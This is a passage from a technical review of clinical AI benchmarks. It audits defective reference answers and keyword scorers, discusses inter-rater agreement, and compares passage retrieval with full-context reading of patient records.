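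| **All** | **400** | **241** | **56.0%** |

The audit included only about five negation questions, although negation is the benchmark's largest category. Weighting each category by its share of the benchmark gives a defect rate of 54%, close to the published 56%, but the negation figure is still based on those few questions.

The most common errors, affecting 28 of the 78 questions that Stinard found problematic, came from the program that labels how a note presents a finding, for example as resolved or uncertain. It labeled "history of heart failure" as resolved, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic disease that the patient still has. It also labeled the edema in "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain, when only the cause was in doubt. In another 16 questions, the reference answer stated the opposite of the chart. In 11, the software treated something else as a clinical finding,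 such as the standard advice to call if a fever develops. In eight, the reference answer gave an order of events that the chart did not support.

The reference answers for "change" questions were wrong for a different reason. They came from comparing the wrong medication lists, so a drug given only in hospital, such as an intravenous antibiotic, looked like a drug the patient had stopped taking at home. A model that read the chart correctly would have contradicted the reference answer.

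Two other physicians reviewed 50 of the questions, and Stinard reports that they found defect rates of 61% to 64%. But one of them, a resident, rated only 31 of 100 references fully correct, which would be a defect rate of 69%.

### A scorer that looks for keywords

ClinicalBench's main scorer searches each answer for words that belong to the question's category, such as "denies" for negation or "suspected" for uncertainty. For the 90 questions in the uncertainty, family history and conditional categories, it doesn't use the reference answer, so correcting the reference can't change the score. For example, any answer that contains "if" passes a conditional question.

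In other categories, the scorer can pass an answer that contradicts the reference. If the reference is that a disease is "currently active", the answer "not found in current records" passes because it contains "current".

One system that Stinard tested looked up facts in the patient graph without a language model. For more than 98% of the questions, it returned a standard message saying it had found no relevant facts. It still scored 27.2% overall because the message began with "No", a negation keyword. The system passed 99.1% of the negation questions and failed all the others.

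The scorer's treatment of abstentions had a larger effect. An earlier version passed many answers such as "insufficient information in the notes" because they contained a keyword. Stinard made some smaller changes and added a rule that fails an abstention unless it also makes a clinical claim. The score without the record fell from about 50% to 21.8%, while the score with the graph fell from about 76% to 68.5%. The apparent benefit of the graph grew from about 26 points to 47, although the answers were the same. The new rule is defensible, since a model that declines to answer hasn't helped the clinician. But a model without the record is right to decline, so its score now depends heavily on how often it declines.

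### Kappa

In the audit, the scorer and Stinard agreed on 130 of 240 answers, or 54.2%. The published counts imply this table:

| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer passes** | 66 | 13 | 79 |
| **Scorer fails** | 97 | 64 | 161 |
| **Total** | 163 | 77 | 240 |

Two raters who decided at random would also agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

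$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts an answer. The scorer accepted 32.9% of the answers and the physician accepted 67.9%. By chance, both would accept 0.329 × 0.679 = 22.4% of the answers and both would reject 0.671 × 0.321 = 21.5%, so $p_e$ is 43.9%. Kappa is then (0.542 − 0.439) / (1 − 0.439) = 0.18, which is poor agreement.

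The scorer was too strict on 97 answers and too lenient on 13. Part of that imbalance comes from the standard of comparison. The 163 accepted answers match the number Stinard rated fully or partly correct, and Stinard rated only 108 fully correct. Wrong reference answers also explain some of the disagreement, but even when the reference was right, the scorer agreed with the physician on only 64.2% of the answers.

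High raw agreement can be just as misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested judges against 6,853 physician labels of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The share of unmet criteria that a judge correctly marks as unmet is more useful than raw agreement.

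### Physicians disagree too

Three physicians rated the same 100 answers, two for each of 50 questions, without knowing which system had written them. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.413, usually described as moderate agreement.

| Rater | Correct without the record | Correct with the patient graph | Gain | Answers rated "partly correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
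| Stinard, senior | 28% | 64% | 36 points | 22 |
| Second senior physician | 24% | 54% | 30 points | 29 |
| Resident | 64% | 66% | 2 points | 10 |

The resident rarely used "partly correct" and rated many borderline answers as correct, including those written without the record, so the graph had little room to improve on those answers. It is hard to say whose ratings to prefer, because the resident had the least experience but was also the only rater with no earlier tie to Stinard, who had built the system. With so few questions, the resident's ratings are also compatible with a true gain of up to about 22 points.

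By majority vote, the gain was 24 points when only fully correct answers counted. It fell to 12 points, no longer statistically significant, when partly correct answers counted too. So about half of the gain depends on where the raters drew the line between partly and fully correct. The "ground truth" in such a study includes a choice of threshold that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Stinard had planned a practice round to align the raters, which might have narrowed the differences, but replaced it with written instructions.

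Agreement also depends on what the raters judge. Chung and colleagues report that clinicians in the VeriFact study agreed on 88.5% of single claims from model-written accounts, but only 66.6% of sentences from accounts by other clinicians. Of those human-written sentences, 19.8% weren't checkable statements, often because they were fragments or too vague.

### Errors in other benchmarks

Defective reference answers are an old problem. emrQA, an early benchmark on clinical notes, has more than a million questions, generated by filling templates with existing annotations. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) had experts answer 50 questions from each of emrQA's two main parts. The experts' answers matched the references exactly for 92% of the questions about relations, such as which treatment was for which problem, but for only 26% of those about medication.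 Many of the medication notes had line breaks in the middle of sentences, and emrQA used whole lines as answers. One reference should have been "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but it lacked the first four words and included part of an unrelated sentence.

These references limit the score that even a perfect system could get. The experts' own medication answers scored 74.7% on word overlap (F1), so the best model's score of about 70% looks mediocre but is close to the limit. Yue and colleagues examined 100 answers scored as wrong and attributed 90% of the errors to the dataset.

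MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a description of the patient. GPT-4 extracted the inputs for the reference answers, and scripts computed the answers from those inputs. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each of the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the original. They kept the new answer only if at least four runs agreed, or three with a near match. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the text. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin.

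Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with the recomputed one in 37. Ye and colleagues chose these cases for their large disagreements, so they are weak evidence about the average question. Across the 887 questions with a recomputed answer, four frontier models scored 16 to 23 points lower when graded against the original answers than against the recomputed ones. Some of that difference may come from mistakes that the tested models share with Gemini.

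The errors in MedCalc-Bench also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one to match the original answers and one to match the recomputed ones. The second copy scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' 50 answers. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 errors in the code that computes the scores. GPT-5.2 reached 95% to 97%, and Krohn-Grimberghe traced most of its remaining errors to faulty reference answers and ambiguous questions.

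Some newer benchmarks have much better references. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 675 question-answer pairs from facts in the notes of Stanford patients, and two physicians reviewed each pair. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete. Filtering left 508 pairs, but the filter was fairly lenient, because a pair could stay even if only one reviewer found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant.

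Even a correct reference can be too narrow. The same researchers looked for other valid ways to read 100 of the questions and found at least one for 87 of them. Scoring each response against the reference it matched best raised recall by 0.12 on average and precision by 0.14. These are upper estimates, because taking the best of several comparisons can never lower a score. The strongest and weakest systems kept their places, but one set-up of the model Kimi K2.6 rose from tenth to fourth for recall.

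Precision against a single reference is especially easy to misread. No system in the study scored above 0.63, but most of the statements that lowered the scores were true but absent from the reference. When the researchers checked the responses to 50 questions against the full record, they found that it supported 99.2% of the statements.

Physician review also has limits at scale. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about discharge summaries, 12 medical experts reviewed 16,072 question-answer pairs in three weeks, or about 1,340 each. Only one expert saw each conversation, so the review could not measure how often a second expert would have disagreed.

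### Calibrating LLM judges

A language model can recognize paraphrases that a keyword scorer misses, but researchers have to check its judgments against clinicians'. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the usual measures for this are the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and the correlation with human ratings.

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) shows that an AI judge's measured agreement with clinicians can depend heavily on which clinician checks it. Basu used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to clinician-written questions about patient records, and two physicians regraded 100 of the answers. The judge marked 14% correct, the stricter physician 13% and the more lenient one 26%. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the stricter physician and 0.572 with the more lenient one. Basu reports that the judge met the minimum kappa of 0.70 set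 in advance, but it did so only with the stricter physician.

In *Med-HEAL* (2026), a GPT-4o judge agreed with the gold standard on answers about discharge summaries 94.0% of the time, compared with 80% to 89% for three medical students. This makes the judge a reasonable substitute for a student on that task, but it may not be as good at other tasks, or even at rating other qualities of the same answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, which is sensible because a judge that counts missing facts well may still be poor at assessing safety.

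A better grader doesn't correct errors in the reference answers. Stinard also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the ClinicalBench answers, and on a pilot set of 30, its grades matched the physician's more often than the keyword scorer's did (56.7% versus 46.7%). But Claude used the same references, and it was grading its own answers.

### When errors cancel

Researchers often argue that scoring errors matter less when two systems answer the same questions, because the errors affect both. This is true only under certain conditions. Suppose that a scorer passes a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A system whose true accuracy is $p$ then gets the score

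$$\text{score}=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for systems A and B, the difference between their scores is

$$\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B=(s-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

Since $s-f$ can't be more than 1, the errors shrink the measured difference between the systems. As long as the scorer passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, the better system still scores higher.

Stinard makes this argument for ClinicalBench, but the audit contradicts it. According to the kappa table, the scorer passed 40% of the answers that the physician accepted and 17% of those that the physician rejected. If those rates had applied equally to both systems, the 31.7-point gap between them in the physician's grades would have shrunk to about 7 points in the scorer's. The scorer's gap on the same questions was 44 points, so its errors favored one system.

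With the graph, the model tended to repeat the question's category, as in "Current state: ...", so its answers contained the keyword. Without the record, it often hedged or declined to answer. On family history questions, the physician rated 90% of the no-record answers at least partly correct, but the scorer passed none of them. Stinard acknowledges the graph system's advantage in an appendix and treats the physicians' ratings as the better evidence.

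Errors in the reference answers can also favor one system, if that system makes the same mistakes. In the audit, the scorer passed every graph-assisted answer to a "change" question, but the physician rated none fully correct. The reference answers to those questions were all defective, and the scorer probably passed the system's answers because they confused hospital and discharge drugs in the same way.

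The graph's physician-rated gain rises from 35 to 41.4 points when only items with correct references count. Stinard argues from this that bad references made the graph look worse overall, but nearly all of the increase comes from removing the "change" questions, which the graph did not help with. The restriction removes all of them, and leaving out only those questions raises the gain to 41 points.

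If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its scores. *Med-HEAL* does this with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which solves the first equation above for the true accuracy:

$$p=\frac{\text{score}-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and passes 70% of a system's answers overall. The system's corrected accuracy is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 67%. If a second system writes more polished answers and the judge passes 40% of its wrong ones, the same 70% score corresponds to an accuracy of 55%. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of answers from each system, because error rates measured on one may not apply to the other.

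## Does retrieving passages beat giving the model all the notes?

In most controlled comparisons, a model answers about as well from a modest amount of retrieved text as from all the notes that fit in its context window. Retrieval costs much less and can reach old notes that don't fit. It tends to do worse when a question depends on how something changed over time, or on which of many similar entries is the latest.

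*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) presents search as the generally accepted solution for records too long to give a model all at once. Many records now fit, and it is harder to say whether search is still worth using for those.

### Facts from one hospital stay

Myers and colleagues compared the two approaches in August 2025 by having GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 list a patient's scans, reconstruct the dates of antibiotic treatment, or name the main diagnoses. Each task used 200 hospital stays. Each model received 20, 40 or 60 retrieved chunks, a matching amount of recent notes, or recent notes up to 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The largest input probably covered most stays in full.

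| Task and measure | Model | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | 60 chunks, about 8,000 tokens | Recent notes, 64,000 tokens | Recent notes, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | GPT-4o-mini | 18.5 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| | o4-mini | 22.2 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Antibiotic names (F1) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.3 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| | o4-mini | 67.1 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
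| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Antibiotic dates (Jaccard) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| | o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | GPT-4o-mini | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| | o4-mini | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 38.5 |

The reference for scans came from the hospital's table of procedures. A scan counted as correct if its type was right and its date was within one day. With 60 chunks, all three models came within four points of their scores with 128,000 tokens. (The paper's text gives o4-mini's gap as 5.56 points, but the detailed results give 3.56.) The models also beat their scores with 64,000 tokens of recent notes, which leaves out the early days of a long stay. Scores were still rising at 60 chunks, so more chunks might have closed the gap.

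Recent notes did very badly at the same length of 8,000 tokens, where o4-mini had a precision of 79% and a recall of 13%. Most of the scans it listed were real, but it had no text about the others. Because these scores were so low, the relative gains that Myers and colleagues report for retrieval are very large, from 364% to 552% depending on the model and scoring rule.

o4-mini did better with 128,000 tokens of notes than with 60 retrieved chunks, mostly because precision was higher (91% versus 85%); recall was nearly equal. One possible reason is that a 128-token chunk often doesn't show whether a scan belongs to the current stay or an earlier one.

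The antibiotics task needs more judgment, because the model has to leave out drugs given for prevention or for other problems. The reference was the drug history infectious disease specialists wrote after reading the chart, and the models saw only notes from before that consultation. The models scored two to five points higher on naming the drugs with retrieval than with 128,000 tokens of notes, but two of them did slightly worse on dates. All three beat a simple rule that copied every anti-infective drug from the hospital's log of doses given, which scored 0.47 on dates.

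Retrieval didn't help with diagnoses. Each model's scores differed by at most about five points across the ways of choosing the text, and none was high.

The location of the evidence seems to partly explain the difference between the tasks. Scans are scattered through a stay, while a patient's main problems tend to recur in every progress note, so the last few notes contain most of them. Antibiotics fall in between. They are mentioned often enough that tripling the number of chunks raised the date score by at most 0.03, but with only 20 chunks the search missed useful information for 32% of the drugs.

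The other is how well a query can describe what it is looking for. The query "X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound" matches the words in the relevant passages, but "What are the patient's diagnoses?" matches a large part of any chart, and the task was to decide which diagnoses mattered. The reference for that decision was also questionable. Myers and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 3, cut the list of billing codes down to the conditions that the discharge summary treated as important. They suspect that the task or the scoring limited how high the results could go. Scored against the full billing list, which includes minor conditions, GPT-4o-mini did improve with more text, from 38.6 with 8,000 tokens of recent notes to 41.8 with 128,000.

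### Chunks or whole notes

Myers and colleagues used a basic search, with one handwritten query per task and no keyword matching or reranking. AlMannaa and colleagues built a stronger one that merges keyword and embedding rankings and then reranks the results. They tested it on four sets of questions about MIMIC patients.

| Dataset | Questions | Type of answer | Source of the answer | Average length of all notes |
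|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliniQG4QA | 1,287 | Passage copied from the text | One clinical note | 4,000 tokens |
| RadQA | 3,509 | Passage copied from the text | One radiology report | 6,000 tokens |
| EHR-DS-QA | 478 | Free text | One note or discharge summary | 46,000 tokens |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | Free text or multiple choice | Often several discharge summaries | 9,000 tokens |

Retrieval had some room to help. On EHRNoteQA's free-text questions, Qwen2.5 32B scored 67.9 for correctness with all the notes and 76.0 with only the notes that the dataset's makers had marked as relevant. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, rose from 75.5 to 82.0. Both scored below 28 with every note except the marked ones. The models therefore sometimes failed to use evidence that was in the full record. On RadQA, where the whole record is only a few pages, the marked report alone gave almost the same scores as all the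 notes.

AlMannaa and colleagues then tried six retrieval settings on the free-text questions with more than 8,000 tokens of notes. Three used the 5, 10 or 15 top-ranked chunks, and three used the whole notes containing the 3, 5 or 7 top-ranked chunks. The last column below is the unweighted average of the six.

| Dataset | Model | All notes | Best of six retrieval settings | Average of the six |
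|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 72.7 (whole notes) | 64.6 |
| | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 70.7 | 70.9 (whole notes) | 65.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 62.5 | 73.5 (chunks) | 68.2 |
| EHR-DS-QA | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3 | 59.3 (chunks) | 54.5 |
| | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 50.3 | 62.0 (chunks) | 55.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 50.3 | 60.5 (chunks) | 55.6 |

The paper concludes that retrieval outperforms full context, and the best of its six retrieval settings wins in every row. But the best of six noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if the methods are equally good. The average setting wins clearly in three rows, roughly ties in one and loses in two. A hospital choosing a setting in advance could expect a result between the average and best scores. So retrieval probably helped on EHR-DS-QA, but on EHRNoteQA the result depends on the model and the setting.

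The pattern for chunks and whole notes is easier to believe because it fits the datasets. If the answer lies in one place, a 512-token chunk is enough and the rest of the note is unnecessary. If the answer combines several discharge summaries, chunks can lose the connections between them. For example, on EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge, Qwen2.5 32B got 90% right with all the notes, 78% to 81% with chunks, and up to 92% with retrieved whole notes. But the longest EHRNoteQA record has only 39,000 tokens, so several whole notes may make up much of a record, and retrieving them may not differ much from giving the model all the notes.

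The correctness scores need some caution. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, was also one of the models tested, and the others all belong to the Qwen family or build on it. A judge that favors its own family would raise the scores with and without retrieval, so the bias may partly cancel. It is more worrying that the judge's scores and the multiple-choice results rank two models differently. On EHRNoteQA with all the notes, the judge scored the 32B model below the 7B model of the same family (62.5 versus 66.9), but the larger model did much better on the multiple-choice version (90% versus 75%).

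On the two datasets with copied passages, AlMannaa and colleagues tested only the 7B models, with five chunks. Correctness rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points. On RadQA, however, a separate measure of whether one answer entails the other fell from 49 to between 28 and 30. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that retrieval performed best there.

### Questions about change over time

AlMannaa and colleagues also sorted the 185 longer EHRNoteQA questions by type. For each type, they counted how often each approach gave the better answer, based on a combination of three automatic measures. The remaining questions were ties.

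| Type of question | Questions | All notes better | Retrieval better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | 41 | 53.7% | 36.6% |
| Clinical status, such as condition at discharge | 47 | 27.7% | 61.7% |
| Specific facts, such as a drug or lab value | 93 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Absent information | 4 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| **All** | **185** | **42.2%** | **48.1%** |

Full context leads retrieval 22 to 15 on questions about change, but a split at least that uneven would turn up about a third of the time if the two were equally good. Retrieval leads 29 to 13 on questions about clinical status, and a split at least that uneven would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the questions, and people who checked 20 of its labels agreed with 17.

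The result for change over time is still plausible. A search ranks each chunk by its own similarity to the question, and a chunk that records a turning point may score low. Sorting the retrieved chunks by date can't recover one that the search missed. In a smaller manual review of answers on which the automatic measures disagreed, full context was more reliable on seven of ten such questions.

Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MedCache* that retrieval did worse by a much larger margin. Their benchmark has 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 MIMIC-IV patients, who average 2,125 laboratory measurements each. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 35B, either the long record or the results of a standard search.

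| Type of question | Long context | Standard retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact in a long history | 73.5% | 29.4% |
| Combine evidence from different times | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| Reason across medical specialties | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| **All** | **70.5%** | **48.9%** |

Retrieval tied with long context on specific facts in EHRNoteQA but failed at them here, most likely because of how often the facts recur. A discharge summary may mention an operation once, while a blood test can appear hundreds of times, and the question may ask for the latest result. Embedding search barely distinguishes between those entries. Long context doesn't solve the problem either. When a question asked for the most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, the long-context system gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same admission, instead of 38.6. Chan and colleagues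 attribute 55% of the long-context errors and 54% of the retrieval errors to outdated evidence. Given the error rates, that is about 16% of all questions with long context and 27% with retrieval.

A search that could filter by test name and sort by date would probably have found the 38.6, so this result doesn't show that every kind of retrieval fails on such questions. The standard search was one of several methods the researchers compared with their own system.

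Two benchmarks from July 2026 were designed to test reasoning across admissions. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) covers 100 MIMIC-IV patients, each with about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens. A language model turned each admission into an invented doctor-patient conversation and wrote questions with answers of at most ten words. Some questions require information from one admission, some require information from several, and others have no answer in the record, in which case the model being tested should say so.

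Every patient's full history fit in GPT-5.1's context window. A judge accepted 88.4% of its answers to questions about a single admission, but only 39.9% when the question required information from several. Every model tested did worse on questions about several admissions, so being able to read a whole record clearly doesn't ensure that a model can connect its parts. The size of the drop is less certain, because a question about how an illness progressed can have several good ten-word answers and the benchmark accepts only one.

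*MedLoCoMo* tested retrieval only with Gemma 3, an older family of open-weight models. The 27B version answered 33.9% of answerable questions correctly with the full history, 41.3% with keyword search and 37.5% with embedding search. Most of the benefit was on single admissions. With keyword search, a combined score that also counts correct abstentions rose from 40.5 to 47.9 for single admissions, but only from 40.1 to 42.0 for multiple admissions. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on a sample of the same questions and also found that retrieving passages generally beat giving the full history. The conversations are tidier than real notes, so neither result shows how well retrieval works with copied text.

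*LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains timelines for 335 MIMIC-IV patients, with about 20 inpatient visits each and 45 medical events per visit. Its tasks cover facts, reasoning about time and clinical decisions. Retrieval and other forms of external memory helped models find information, but performance on decisions depended mostly on the model's immediate context. The models used explicit timestamps well but had trouble inferring when an event happened.

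### One search or several

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful reference answers of any of these comparisons. It used German-language records from a Munich hospital for patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat for many years. Two oncologists independently answered each question from the chart, and a senior hematologist settled their disagreements. The final set had 469 questions about 100 patients. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, answered them in four ways.

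| Method | Agreement with experts, Munich | Agreement with experts, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Single embedding search | 71.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeated search | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Full context | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Agent | 79.6% | 84.9% |

The repeated search splits the question into smaller ones, combines keyword and embedding results, reranks them and searches again if the evidence looks insufficient. It tied with full context, while a single search scored about four points lower overall. The gap was larger on the hardest questions, which apply formal medical criteria to evidence from several documents and dates. On those, the single search scored 48.9%, while the repeated search and full context both scored between 55% and 56%. Testing only a single search can therefore understate how well retrieval can work.

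The ranking changed on MIMIC-IV, where full context came last. That check had only 89 questions about 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for the three simpler methods overlap, so it can't show which of them is best.

The agent plans its steps, chooses search tools and can run medical scoring calculators. It scored about four points higher than full context, but most of that gain may come from its library of written instructions for different kinds of question rather than from flexible search. Without the library, it scored 76.6%, less than a point above full context. Removing any one of the other components lowered its score by at most 0.4 points. Moll and colleagues could also have given such instructions to the full-context model.

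### Records longer than the window

Retrieval has its clearest advantage when the needed text doesn't fit in the context window. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* tests this on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The patients were from Stanford and had a median of 400 notes. In the main baseline, each model received the latest notes until its window was full. A second baseline capped the notes at 180,000 tokens.

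For 63 of the questions, some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back. Recall of the reference answer's facts was lower on those questions than on the rest, by 0.16 with a full window and by 0.25 with the 180,000-token limit. With retrieval, there was no significant drop. In one case, a doctor needed to know how the patient's atrial fibrillation had been managed when it first appeared, but GPT-5.4 couldn't find the note because the note was outside the window.

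Larger context windows will reduce this problem but not remove it. In the most extreme case, the earliest evidence for an answer was 7.2 million tokens back.

Retrieval also helped with some facts that were inside the window. For a patient with a cough and shortness of breath, retrieval found a 2019 lung test that showed severe obstruction. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the test when it read the recent notes in bulk. Another patient had a history of myelofibrosis, a disease that scars the bone marrow. When asked for the latest bone marrow biopsy, the model contradicted itself about whether one existed. With retrieval, it found the report, which was normal. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen.

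The Munich records may show the same effect. Among the ten patients with the longest records, around 245,000 tokens or more, full context scored 61.8%, repeated search 63.9% and the agent 75.3%. For these patients, the oldest documents had to be left out of the full context. But accuracy fell more between the shortest and longest records with a single search (26.5 points) than with full context (19.6). A longer record also contains more wrong passages that a search could retrieve. The longest-record group has only ten patients, so Moll and colleagues rightly treat these figures as exploratory.

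### Do better models need retrieval less?

The best available evidence suggests that retrieving passages improves accuracy for smaller models but not for the strongest one tested. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* compared small and large models on the same questions. Embedding search raised recall by 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had scored 0.43 with a full context window, by 0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 0.03 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.78 with a full context window, and no combination of model and method scored higher, so retrieval could at best match long context for that model.

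The frontier models in that test were not the strongest available by December 2026, but retrieval still did not put them at a disadvantage. Across all the models, embedding search matched or exceeded the full window on recall, and a judge preferred its answers for completeness in 61% of comparisons.

The type of search also mattered. Keyword search raised recall by 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but lowered it by 0.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Nano. In each case, recall was about 0.1 lower than with embedding search. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 direct its own searches lowered recall by 0.08 compared with filling the window. That agent could search only by keyword, which may be why it did much worse than the agent in Munich. Its recall was 0.20 lower on questions that combine several encounters than on simpler ones, compared with a drop of 0.13 for embedding search and 0.12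 for the full window.

Other studies agree only in part. AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from retrieval. Their multiple-choice results fit this, since retrieval added at most nine points for Qwen2.5 7B and at most two for Qwen2.5 32B. But on free-text EHRNoteQA answers, the 32B model gained the most. Moll and colleagues tested five models, and the agent's advantage was smaller for the two that had done best without it.

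In Chan and colleagues' test of a fairly recent model, long context beat standard retrieval by 22 points. This may be because models have improved at reading long inputs while the search has stayed the same, since a better model can ignore irrelevant text but can't recover a fact that the search left out.

### Cost and delay

Users usually pay for a language model by the token, so the price of a short answer depends mostly on the length of the input. In Myers and colleagues' imaging task, 60 retrieved chunks came to about 8,000 tokens, a ninth of the notes from an average stay.

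For the Stanford questions, embedding search used 69% fewer tokens than a full window, averaged over the models. Retrieving the best 50 chunks keeps the input near 50,000 tokens however long the record is. The researchers estimate that this would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by $837, or 86%. The cost per question would fall from roughly $1.90 to $0.27. That saving is small for a doctor with one question, but it adds up for a hospital that answers thousands a day.

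In the tests by Chan and colleagues, standard retrieval halved the input, from 29,700 tokens per question to 14,500, but lowered accuracy by 22 points. Their own method, which uses even less input, stores dated facts by medical specialty and uses a small classifier to decide which specialties a question needs. In one comparison, the model scored 94.5% with about 1,600 tokens chosen this way, 85.9% with the complete store of 16,800 tokens, and 69.5% when an embedding search chose the specialties. Good selection can therefore produce more accurate answers than giving the model everything, but the classifier was trained on examples of which questions need which specialties, and a hospital would have to create its own examples.

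The search adds almost no delay. Chan and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds to choose specialties by embedding search and the same with the classifier. Using the language model to choose took 343 milliseconds and was no more accurate than the classifier. Processing the input takes longer than searching, and the model must finish it before writing the first word, so shorter prompts give faster answers. An agent loses some of that speed because each new round of searching requires another call to the model.

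Retrieval saves less when a user asks several questions about the same patient. A server can store its processed version of the record and reuse it whenever a new prompt starts with the same text, so ten questions don't require processing the full record ten times. Retrieved chunks change with each question, so the server has to process most of them afresh. The saving from retrieval would then be well below 86%.

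## How does retrieval make answers worse?

Retrieval makes an answer worse when the search leaves out evidence the model needed or adds text that misleads it. Researchers usually isolate these failures on Wikipedia and other general text, where they can control which passages the model receives. For hospitals, their figures are therefore a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

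### Missed evidence

Suppose a patient bled while taking a blood thinner, and a doctor asks whether the record contains any reason not to restart one. A full answer needs five facts from different visits: why the patient took the drug, when the patient bled, where the bleeding came from, what the follow-up endoscopy showed and how well the kidneys work. If the search finds each fact with probability $r$, independently of the others, it finds all five with probability $r^5$.

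| Chance of finding each fact | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Answers in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* rest on a median of five facts and as many as 21. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each fact, it would find all 21 only about a third of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic when several facts share a note, because retrieving that note finds them all. But it also ignores that facts compete for a fixed number of places in the prompt.

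Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, measured how often a search succeeds when each chunk is a whole visit. They used 4,771 questions about synthetic doctor-patient conversations, which a language model had written from MIMIC-IV's tables. The top-ranked visit was a hit for 59.5% of the questions, the top five contained one for 92.6%, and the top ten for 97.9%. At a success rate of 92.6%, five independent searches would all succeed only 68% of the time. Accuracy did not consistently improve when Wang and colleagues retrieved five or ten visits instead of three.

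Missing facts were the main failure in *A Living Benchmark*. Across all combinations of model and method, answers contained between 28% and 78% of the reference facts, though the record supported almost everything they stated. The paper suggests that omissions may be more dangerous than hallucinations, because a clinician who checks each claim in an answer won't discover what it left out.

### Broken time order

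Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 1.1 on 2 May, 2.4 on 9 May and 1.2 on 9 June, and a doctor asks whether the kidneys are getting worse. A system that retrieves only the two May results will answer yes, although the patient has recovered. It can miss the June result because a chunk's similarity score doesn't reflect whether it contains the latest result.

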